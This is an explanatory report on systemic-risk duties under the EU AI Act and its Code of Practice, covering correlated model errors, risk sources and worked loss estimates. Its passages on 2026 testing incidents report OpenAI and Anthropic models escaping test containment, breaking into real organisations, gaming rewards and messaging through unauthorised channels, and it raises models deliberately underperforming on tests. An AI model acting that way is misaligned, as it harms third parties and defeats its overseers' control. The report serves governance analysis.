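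Harm that begins outside the EU can qualify too. Article 2 applies to providers wherever they are based, and Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, release and use, with no limit on where these take place. The main obstacle is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. That exclusion is in tension with Article 55, which names development as a source of risk. One way to reconcile the two is to read the Act as leaving the testing itself unregulated, but requiring a provider who later places the model on the market to account for risks that arose during its development. This reading would not cover a model that the provider never places on the market.

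The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such cases at all.

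The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which their models breached containment, and "whether the EU was affected". The Commission was still assessing their replies in early December 2026, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A finding that no one in the EU was harmed would matter for the incident, but it would not settle whether there was a duty to assess the risk, because Article 55 covers possible risks and an agent that can break into an American company can presumably break into a European one.

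### One model's effects and the effects of all models

An assessment at Union level can mean estimating what a single model could do to the whole EU, which Article 55 requires of its provider, or what all the models on the market could do together. No provider can make the second estimate alone, because it would need its competitors' test results, training data and customer lists. Article 55 also makes the information that authorities obtain under it confidential.

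A simple calculation shows how far the results can diverge. Suppose 20 models are on the market and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a severe event, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such event is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

where p is the yearly chance for each model and n the number of models. Over five years it rises to about 63%. Each of the 20 providers could correctly report a risk of 1% and reasonably call it low, while the EU faced a risk that few people would accept. To keep the combined chance at 1% a year, each model would have to stay below about 0.05%. A provider cannot derive that limit from its own model, since the limit depends on how many others there are.

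The chance of at least one event in a year depends heavily on whether the events are independent. If one hacking technique worked on all 20 models, the events might all happen in the same year or not at all. The chance of at least one event would then fall to 1%, but a year with any events would have 20. The average is 0.2 events per year whether or not the events are independent, so an assessor who looked only at averages would see no difference.

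The same problem arises when many services depend on a few models. Suppose five services each fail 2% of the time, whether each runs on its own independent model or all five share one.

| | Five independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of services down | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one is down | 9.6% | 2% |
| Chance that all five are down | 0.00000032% (about 3 in a billion) | 2% |

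Each service is equally reliable in both columns, and its customers could not tell which arrangement they were in. A shared model even makes it less likely that any service is down at a given moment. But the last row matters most if the five services are the emergency call centres of neighbouring regions, which normally cover for each other.

Different models are unlikely to be fully independent, and even a weak correlation between their failures is enough to change the result. Suppose that only one in ten of each model's failures has a cause common to all five, such as an error in shared training data. All five then fail together about 0.2% of the time, more than 600,000 times as often as independent models would.

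### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Researchers call heavy reliance on the same or similar models "algorithmic monoculture". As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared method can look best to each organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off than less accurate but independent methods would. Competing hospitals or banks may each be acting sensibly when they all pick the best available model.

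*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on whether different models make the same mistakes. It uses the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions from another. For each pair of models, it measures how often they chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. Pairs among the 71 models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Pairs among the 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

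Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to agree more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. This is especially relevant to Article 55, which applies to the most advanced models. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A provider might therefore not know that its model shared nearly all its weaknesses with a competitor's.

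Some of this agreement may be harmless. If a leaderboard's answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so two unrelated models might both choose them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that any measurement of monoculture depends on how often one expects independent models to agree, and on which models and questions one compares. Models can easily agree more often than random guessing would predict, so a regulator would need a better baseline to decide whether companies had made their models too similar. The reason for the agreement makes no difference, however, to someone whom five models wrongly reject.

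Kim and colleagues also simulated such rejections in a labour market where each firm used a language model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). If all 20 used one model with a fixed ranking, 75% would get none. When each firm picked one of the available models at random, about 20% still got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% does not measure unfairness. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Peng and Garg in which monoculture benefits applicants on average, because those who get offers have more to choose from.

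Copies of one model are more alike still, though not identical. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 study of forecasting errors, follows Kleinberg and Raghavan in treating the errors of institutions that share a model as perfectly correlated. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation in an experiment in which AI agents bet on the answers to 50 questions. Between agents that ran on the same model it was about 0.68, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. The number of independent forecasters to which such a group is equivalent is

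N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of agents and ρ the correlation. For ten agents this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. The ten together were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone at 70.2%. An organisation that asks ten copies of a model for a second opinion gets very little for its trouble.

Shared errors can also distort the assessment. Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that such a grader overrates models weaker than itself because it accepts mistakes it would also have made, and that the effect is stronger for models from the same company. A provider that used a related model to grade its safety tests could therefore miss failures the two models share.

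These experiments concern exam questions, job applications and forecasts, not severe accidents, so using a correlation of 0.68 in an estimate of cyberattacks would be a mistake. But they do make independence a poor default assumption, and a provider cannot replace it with a measured figure for the models that its competitors keep private.

### Four levels of systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which AI can create systemic risk: a single model, several models, a model combined with a platform, and a model inside an institution. Article 55 covers some of these levels more fully than others.

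A single model creates a systemic risk when many services depend on it, so that one fault or bias affects them all. The duty covers this case best because the provider can test the model and can often see who buys it. In the example of the five services, the model's provider may be the only company that knows they all run on the same model. The provider knows less about who uses the model if it sells through resellers, and less still if anyone can download it.

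Several models can together create a risk when they fail in the same way or react to each other, as when similar models used by financial firms all sell at once. A provider can test its own model against publicly available competitors, and the duty arguably requires this where the danger is foreseeable. But the provider cannot find out how many banks use each model. An alert from the scientific panel would also fit such a case poorly, because Article 90 refers to "a" model that poses a risk and requires the panel to name the contact point of that model's provider.

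At the level of model and platform, Hacker and colleagues cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which produced sexual images of real people without their consent, and the social network X, where the images reached an audience. The two businesses had the same owner, which could have examined both, but a model's provider usually does not control how a platform recommends content. Recital 118 of the Act presumes that a model built into a very large platform meets the AI Act's risk duties if the platform meets those of the DSA, except for significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if someone assesses the model and the platform together, including how each worsens the other's risks.

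When institutions use a model, people there make decisions that the provider can only partly foresee. Predictive policing is one of Hacker and colleagues' examples. Police using software trained on biased records send more officers to the same districts, and the arrests they make there may then seem to confirm the prediction. The harm depends on how far the police trust the software, which a test of the underlying model cannot measure. Article 55 still covers the model's foreseeable use, which can matter when police forces in ten countries buy ten different products built on one model. Under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, these are ten separate products, and the model's provider may be the first to notice that they share a flaw.

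## Tracing a risk to its sources in development, release and use

If ten products built on one model share a flaw, Article 55 requires the provider to look for the cause, which may lie in the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. Knowing the cause helps the provider decide where to intervene. The provider can retrain a model that helps people attack power grids because of something in its training data, but retraining may achieve little if the problem is that customers can switch off the model's safeguards.

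### What a source is

The Act does not define a source, but the Code defines it as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk, "alone or in combination with other factors". Suppose a model can find weaknesses in hospital software, and anyone who rents the model can connect it to the internet. The ability and the connection are both sources. Together they create a hazard, which is the engineering term for something that can cause harm. Here, the hazard is an automated intruder that can reach hospital networks. A scenario describes how the harm could happen, such as a gang using the model to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom. The harm is what happens to the patients whose operations the hospital then cancels.

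A source of systemic risk may not cause harm directly. The Code lists user numbers as a source, for example, because a small defect can become a large problem when a model has many users. Many sources never lead to harm, so a provider that has found one still has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

### The Code's list

Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists 37 potential sources, which signatories must consider when they identify systemic risks. The list is open-ended.

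| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (what a model can do) | 14 | Attacking computer systems, helping with weapons, persuading or deceiving people, planning far ahead, evading human oversight, automating AI research, using tools |
| Propensities (what a model tends to do) | 10 | Departing from what people intended, hallucinating, discriminating, disregarding legal duties, colluding with other models |
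| Affordances and other sources (the conditions of release and use) | 13 | Access to tools and computing power, release strategy, degree of human oversight, safeguards that attackers can remove, exposure to theft, number of users, interactions with other AI |

Capabilities and propensities call for different tests, since a very capable model may behave well and a clumsy one may be reckless. To measure a capability, testers push the model to do its best at a task such as breaking into a practice server. To measure a propensity, they give it an ordinary task and watch whether it does something nobody asked for.

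Customers pay for many of the listed capabilities, such as tool use and planning, so a provider will seldom want to remove these sources of risk. It has to work on the conditions around them instead, for example by limiting what the model can access.

The last group also includes factors outside the model, such as the balance between attackers and defenders and the vulnerability of the environment the model might affect. If a hospital stops installing security updates, the risk from a model that can attack hospitals rises, even though the model has not changed and its provider has done nothing.

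The list covers less of how a model acquires its properties. It has no entry for training data or for the behaviour that training rewards, even though development is the first stage that Article 55 names. A provider could also use the list to reason circularly, by tracing the risk of cyberattacks to "offensive cyber capabilities" and stopping there. To find something it can change, it would have to trace the risk further back, to the data and tasks from which the model learned those capabilities.

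### A wider list from the research literature

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) do include training data in the longer list they drew from academic writing for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They found 1,781 documents in three databases, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, which left 112 documents for a closer check. Of these, 86 went into the review.

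From these they compiled 13 categories of systemic risk: control, democracy, discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. They also listed 50 contributing sources. Some resemble the Code's entries, such as the ability to persuade and weak resistance to adversarial inputs. Others do not come from any single model or company, including races between developers, geopolitical competition, regulation that lags behind technology, and algorithmic monoculture. The Code's list has no entry for races between developers or algorithmic monoculture, although its entries on user numbers and on interactions with other AI relate to monoculture.

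Two of the 50 entries, "AI objectives misaligned with human intentions" and "indifference to human values", describe nearly the same thing. Others, such as the difficulty of recognising slow or subtle harm, are reasons an assessor might miss a risk, not causes of the risk. Uuk and colleagues call the taxonomy a first version based on a rapid review. They did not judge whether any of the risks or sources was plausible, so an entry shows only that scholars have discussed a source.

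Later work has mostly made the catalogues longer. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 earlier taxonomies and frameworks, and found that people often use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) may be more useful to a provider, because it covers sources of risk in development, training and deployment, along with methods for managing them.

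Uuk and colleagues also write that systemic risks do not often have a single source and tend to build up gradually, more like climate change than an accident. This is awkward for Article 55, because every provider could investigate a decline in public trust and find that its own model contributed only a little. Tracing works better for sudden events that leave a record, and several occurred in 2026.

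### Development: the testing incidents of 2026

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began in a test of how well several OpenAI models could exploit software weaknesses. The test ran with reduced safeguards because it was meant to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models, chiefly the internal research model, got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

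OpenAI traced the behaviour to four tendencies. The models cheated to get rewards, kept going when a task looked impossible, communicated through unauthorised channels, and adopted one another's goals. Two of these tendencies were visible in the training records. Probing of the surrounding infrastructure and unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and training reinforced the probing.

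The test itself was another source, because it included tasks that the models could not finish honestly but would not give up on. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the models discussed in their unauthorised messages.

OpenAI had some of this evidence before the break-in. One team saw the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant the messages were. The company measured the rising rates in its training records only afterwards, using monitors it had improved with hindsight. A provider can therefore hold evidence of a risk's source for weeks without recognising it.

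After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. At that point, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models.

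Anthropic revised its view six weeks later. Its alignment assessment of September 2026 adds a fourth incident and identifies two tendencies in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and the other is recklessness in pursuit of a task. The researchers restarted the models from points in the original records and changed the evidence available to them. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, kept attacking when they made it clearer that its environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

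In the Code's terms, the main source had moved from the third group, access and infrastructure security, to the second, what a model tends to do. The choice of main source matters because the remedies differ. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but isolation would leave the tendencies in place for the next time a model had legitimate access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case of this that had already occurred, in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately connected it.

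In OpenAI's case, the models were skilled enough to obtain internet access for themselves, whereas the Code treats access to tools as a condition of release and use that people grant or withhold. A provider may misjudge both capability and access if it assesses them separately and rates access as low because the test network is closed.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause in its training. Its earlier publications had described milder forms of both tendencies, but its checks before release did not reveal anything this severe. When it later simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The company treats these figures with caution because the newer models always correctly stated that they were in a simulation before acting.

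Only the provider could have produced most of this evidence. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its first account had noticed nothing. One victim was a security company that the model had never targeted. Its scanner automatically installed malicious software that the model had published, as did 14 other systems. Anthropic's first search missed a set of records, so the fourth incident was found late. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million records. Meta has reported similar behaviour in testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

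### Does the duty cover a model not yet on the market?

If a provider later releases a model, the duty also covers the model's development. Signatories to the Code commit to assessing risks throughout the model's life, including before release, and to continuing development only while they judge the risks acceptable. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public, and cites an estimate from early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

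The Act is harder to apply to a model that never goes on sale, like the one behind most of the July incident. Its provider has not placed it on the market in the ordinary sense, but Pistillo examines two ways the Act could still cover it.

One option is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include a company's use of a model in its own business. The Commission's guidelines support this, because their examples of placing a model on the market include one used for internal processes. But as Pistillo concedes, the broad reading would leave little difference between placing on the market and "putting into service", the Act's term for supplying a system for first use, including the provider's own use.

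He finds the other route more persuasive. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its model into its own AI system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Companies nearly always connect the models they use internally to code, data and computing power, which makes each model part of a system. On this reading, an unreleased model that writes software for the provider's staff would come under Article 55, at least if some of that staff worked in the EU. How far "in the Union" extends is still unclear.

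Even so, two exclusions remain. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes testing, which Pistillo thinks arguably includes the work before internal deployment. OpenAI's research model was in training and testing, so Article 2(8) would probably keep it outside the Act unless the company was already using it in the EU. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and this one was unplanned.

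According to OpenAI, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the July incident. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes that model as OpenAI's flagship. The exclusion would not apply to a model already on the market.

The duty is least certain during testing, which is odd from a safety standpoint because that is when safeguards are weakest and the provider's records are fullest. Pistillo contrasts this with California's Senate Bill 53, which expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

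### Placing on the market: how a model is released

At release, the provider decides how much control it will keep. If it offers the model as an online service, it can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can download a copy and train the safeguards out of it, and the provider cannot recall that copy. Staged releases fall between these options. The provider starts with vetted customers and widens access as it learns more.

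The effect of safeguards depends on the other sources present. As a rough illustration, the number of harmful requests that succeed in a year is

H = U × m × a × (1 − b)

where U is the number of users, m the share who mean harm, a the number of attempts each of them makes and b the share of attempts that the safeguards block. With 50 million users, one malicious user in 100,000, 20 attempts each and safeguards that block 99%, H is 100. Doubling the number of users doubles it. If the same people can remove the safeguards, it rises to 10,000. Real attackers learn from failed attempts, so a constant blocking rate flatters the safeguards.

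A provider can have good evidence about this stage. It can record how much effort its testers needed to remove the safeguards, and under the Code it should compare the model's risks with and without them. The Code's definition of "model" includes versions with few or no safeguards, so a provider cannot assess only the versions it sells. It also knows its direct customers. After publishing the weights, however, it has no reliable count of the copies or the people using them.

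The Code lists exposure to theft as a source of risk because theft in effect releases a model without the provider's consent. Signatories must protect a model's weights until they delete or publish them.

### Use: what people do with the model

Deliberate misuse is the source of risk that providers of online services watch most closely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. These cases show what attackers attempt, which tests before release cannot show. They include only misuse the company detected, so a short list could mean either little abuse or poor detection.

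Customers who mean no harm can also be a source of risk. The Code's list of sources includes using a model for tasks that do not suit its abilities and giving it too little human oversight. Neither looks like abuse in a provider's logs. For example, a request to summarise a patient's notes looks the same whether a doctor will check the summary or a computer will act on it unchecked.

To learn about such uses, signatories must monitor a model after release. Samwald and colleagues suggest methods such as collecting user feedback, providing anonymous reporting channels, watching public forums and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. A signatory that sells its own products built on the model must also monitor the model in those products.

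### From a habit in training to harm across the EU

In a hypothetical case, training rewards a model for finishing tasks, and the model occasionally bypasses an access restriction when it should report that it is stuck. A software company builds the model into an assistant that maintains hospital computers and sells it to 400 hospitals in nine member states. One night, a faulty update stalls at many hospitals at once. In dozens of them, the assistant switches off the same security control to finish the update, and their booking systems fail.

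| Step | What happens | What the provider knows |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns to get round restrictions | Test results and records, if someone searches them for this behaviour |
| Release | The software company buys access through a cloud reseller | Perhaps only the reseller's name and the volume of requests |
| Product design | The assistant receives administrator rights and little supervision | Nothing, unless the company says so |
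| Spread | 400 hospitals install the assistant | Nothing, since the customer list belongs to the company |
| Harm | Hospitals in nine countries cancel operations | News of computer failures, probably with no mention of the model |

The provider has only a partial view of what happens at the reseller and cannot see how the software company designs its product. That design creates the danger, because the model's habit would only be a nuisance without administrator rights. The provider may know about the habit and the software company knows about the rights, but neither knows about both. Each hospital sees a local failure, and nine national authorities may each see a handful of them.

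Better testing would be of limited help, because it can miss a failure that is rare per task but frequent across many hospitals. Suppose the model gets round a restriction once in every 10,000 tasks on which it gets stuck. A provider that tests it on 2,000 such tasks has only an 18% chance of seeing this happen at least once (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰). If the assistant gets stuck 50 times a week at each of the 400 hospitals, it will happen about twice a week, or roughly 100 times a year. A rate of this order is plausible. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500, although those runs covered many different tests, so the figure does not measure how often any one model misbehaves.

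### Models and the products built on them

Carey argues that the Act leaves a gap here because it places its duties about systemic risk on model providers, while harm comes about through the systems built on their models. A product built on a model with systemic risk has to meet some transparency rules, such as marking AI-generated output, but faces closer scrutiny only if it falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories. The hospital assistant might well fall outside them, since it maintains computers and makes no decisions about patients. Carey fears that companies could exploit the gap by running powerful models inside products that the law treats as nearly harmless.

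His claim that every product necessarily takes on the systemic risk of its model is too strong. A capable model could hardly bring down a power grid through a product that only accepts menus and translates them. But the example also supports his main point. The Code lists access to tools and the degree of human oversight as sources of risk, and the firm that builds the product usually decides both, but Article 55 does not require that firm to assess those decisions.

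To address this, the Code requires signatories to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, what software others may build the model into and how much computing power it will have there. They must also make it easy for downstream firms and users to report serious incidents, and the Code encourages agreements with those firms to share information about risks. If the software company in the example reported the first failure, the provider could warn other customers before the second one happened.

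This narrows the gap most for models that run on the provider's own servers, where logs can corroborate a report, and much less for downloaded models. The Code also does not bind the downstream firm, which may prefer not to reveal a fault in its own product. The provider has to document how others have integrated its model only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of it, so a provider that asks few questions will have little to document.

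Carey warns that simply extending the duty to every firm that builds on a model could overwhelm small companies and divide risk management among too many firms. A narrower rule might apply only to firms that give a model extensive permissions, requiring them to tell its provider and to report when something goes wrong. Even this rule would not fully address products that switch between models from several providers according to price or task. When one of these products fails, each provider has a record of only the requests it received, and only the firm that built the product can reconstruct the full sequence.

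## How a provider estimates a risk, judges it and reduces it

After tracing a risk to its sources, a provider has to estimate its size and decide whether to release the model despite it. Signatories to the Code's Safety and Security chapter identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they reduce it and repeat the steps. The first seven of the chapter's ten commitments cover this cycle.

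Suppose that 50 criminal groups try each year to paralyse the computers of a large European port. A provider whose new model is good at finding weaknesses in software wants to know how much the model would help them.

### Rules set in advance

Under Commitment 1, the provider first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a set of standing rules for all its models. In it, the provider explains how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable and which safeguards each level of risk would require. The provider also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level reached so far. It must adopt the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market (Samwald et al.). The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

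The order matters because providers choose their own risk tolerance. CSET argues that writing down a limit beforehand keeps them from adjusting that tolerance when they decide whether to release a model. This protection is limited, because a signatory may revise its framework as long as it records what changed and why. Once a model is on the market, the signatory must also review the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a near miss suggests that the model's risks are no longer acceptable.

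The framework also sets trigger points for quick tests during development. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has drafted a sample text for developers, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It proposes such tests at every doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), after each later phase of training, and before the model gets new tools or new teams gain access to it. Simple automated tests are enough at these points because they only need to show when a fuller assessment is due.

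### From a list of risks to scenarios

Commitment 2 also requires the provider to develop scenarios for each systemic risk it has listed. In the port example, a group might rent access to the model under a false name, use it to find a flaw in the software that directs the cranes, and lock the system until the port pays. From this scenario, the provider can see that it needs to measure how well the model finds flaws in industrial software, how often its filters recognise such requests, and how often such groups already succeed.

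Under the Code, the provider decides how many scenarios to develop and how detailed to make them, and the later steps build on those scenarios. A provider that imagines only human attackers may never test whether the model would break into the port's network by itself while carrying out another task. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did this to real organisations in 2026. Partly for this reason, signatories must also carry out open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for behaviour that the scenarios don't cover.

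### Analysing each risk

The analysis under Commitment 3 starts with information that does not depend on the model, such as incident databases, expert interviews and market studies. From these sources the provider might learn that 2% of attempted attacks on ports succeed and that a successful attack costs €200 million on average. It should also find out what other available models can do, because criminals who can get the same help elsewhere gain less from a new model.

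The provider then evaluates the model itself, using methods such as question sets, practice attacks and human uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without the model. The results must be accurate, reproducible and informative about the world outside the test. Evaluators must try to draw out everything the model can do, with at least the skill and tools that the attackers in the scenario would have. They must also guard against the model recognising a test and deliberately doing badly. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations and normally requires independent outside evaluators to take part.

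Even a well-run study can rarely measure the quantity that matters. Suppose the model would raise the groups' success rate from 2% to 3%. An uplift study that tried to detect this difference would need

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)² = 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

where n is the number of teams in each half of the study, and p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with the model. The factor 7.84 reflects two common statistical standards, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real effect. Nobody is going to recruit 7,600 teams of hackers.

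Providers therefore test parts of an attack, such as finding a flaw or writing code to exploit it, and use risk modelling to connect the parts to the harm. A model that finds flaws is dangerous if most groups currently fail because they cannot find one, but the same test score matters much less if they fail because port staff notice the intrusion and disconnect the network. The provider uses the modelling to estimate how probable and how severe the harm is.

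The last part of the analysis is monitoring after release, which continues for as long as the model is on the market. Counting disasters is too slow a way to detect an increase in rare events. If ports normally suffer one successful attack a year and the model raises this to 1.5, it would take about 36 years of records to establish the increase by the same statistical standards. The provider therefore has to look for earlier signs, such as code from its model in known malware, breaches of its terms of use, or flaws that outsiders report for a reward.

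### A worked estimate

At a success rate of 2%, the 50 groups carry out one successful attack a year on average. At 3% they carry out 1.5, so the model adds half an attack, or €100 million in losses. A safeguard that removes 80% of the increase leaves €20 million. As a formula,

L = N × (p₁ − p₀) × C × (1 − m)

where L is the added loss per year, N the number of groups, C the cost of a successful attack and m the share of the increase that the safeguard removes.

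Suppose the provider decided in advance to accept an added loss of up to €50 million a year. On these figures, it can release the model, but it is unlikely to know any input to within a factor of two. The table varies one input at a time over an invented range and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Range | Added loss across the range | Verdict changes if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
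| Groups that attempt an attack | 50 | 20 to 150 | €8 million to €60 million | more than 125 |
| Success rate with the model | 3% | 2.5% to 5% | €10 million to €60 million | above 4.5% |
| Cost of a successful attack | €200 million | €50 million to €1 billion | €5 million to €100 million | above €500 million |
| Share of the increase removed by the safeguard | 80% | 95% to 40% | €5 million to €60 million | below 50% |

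Any one of the four inputs can reverse the verdict. The added loss ranges from €250,000 with all four at their most favourable values to €2.7 billion with all four at their least favourable. Such extremes would rarely coincide if the inputs were independent, but the inputs may be linked. A model that is better at hacking than its provider believes may also attract more criminals and be better at getting past the safeguard.

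The added loss also depends on the success rate without the model, because only the increase over that rate counts. If that rate is actually 1%, the added loss doubles to €40 million.

The formula also assumes that the same 50 groups would attempt attacks with or without the model. If the model makes attacks easy enough that another 30 groups try, there are 2.4 successes a year (80 × 0.03) instead of one. The added loss is €280 million before the safeguard and €56 million after it, so the provider would have to withhold the model even though every figure in the table was correct.

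An average cost of €200 million can also hide a rare catastrophe, as expected losses always can.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Under Commitment 4 of the Code, the provider defines risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be beyond the model's current abilities. The provider may add estimates of probability or loss, but the Code does not require them or a limit in euros. If tiers do not suit a risk outside the four that the Code specifies, the provider may use other criteria for that risk.

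METR's sample text contains one such tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches this tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must protect it against theft by most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities. METR offers this tier as an illustration of the format and warns that the safeguards may be insufficient.

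Unlike the port calculation, a capability tier does not require the provider to know how many criminals there are, so the provider can test for it before release. But for the same reason, it is a poor guide to the size of the harm. A model with a thousand vetted customers and one with a hundred million anonymous users can be in the same tier. Since Article 55 concerns effects on the EU as a whole, a provider that relies on capability alone leaves out much of what makes the risk systemic.

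Each decision must include a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests underestimated it, or attackers get round the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. In the port example, three of the four inputs can each triple the estimate. The provider might therefore reasonably require a central estimate of no more than a third of its limit, or about €17 million, in which case the model that passed with an estimate of €20 million would fail.

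If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the provider must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then identify and analyse the risks again and decide again whether they are acceptable. It must also judge the overall systemic risk, although the Code gives no method for combining results such as a middling one on cyberattacks and a worrying one on biological weapons.

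### How providers set their tiers

Anthropic defines its thresholds mainly through descriptions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

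Two other thresholds cover AI systems that could carry out sabotage and AI that automates research. The research threshold is the closest to being numerical. A model meets it if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before, for reasons that probably include automation. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective compute, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain.

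Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, and recognises that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. This approach is hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement for measurable tiers.

Earlier versions were firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy tied each capability level to required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic's reason was that if a careful company pauses alone, careless ones may set the pace. thezvi's critical review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that people had relied on the earlier promises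 when making important decisions. Anthropic has since published four more versions, the latest in July, so even a written policy can change several times between one model and the next.

This policy alone is not enough to judge Anthropic's compliance with the Code, because the company addresses legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents. These include a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published for California's law on frontier AI. According to Anthropic, the framework uses a tiered system to evaluate capabilities. The company's page on its voluntary commitments shows that it covers all four of the Code's specified risks. Two of these, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, have no threshold of their own in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

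Other companies have defined their thresholds differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares company frameworks, as they stood in November 2025, with the Code. xAI had set numerical thresholds, while Anthropic's were mostly qualitative. Google DeepMind used "critical capability levels" together with alert thresholds, which warn that a model may be approaching one of those levels. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) records that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained in July 2026, days before enforcement began, how its practices fit the Code.

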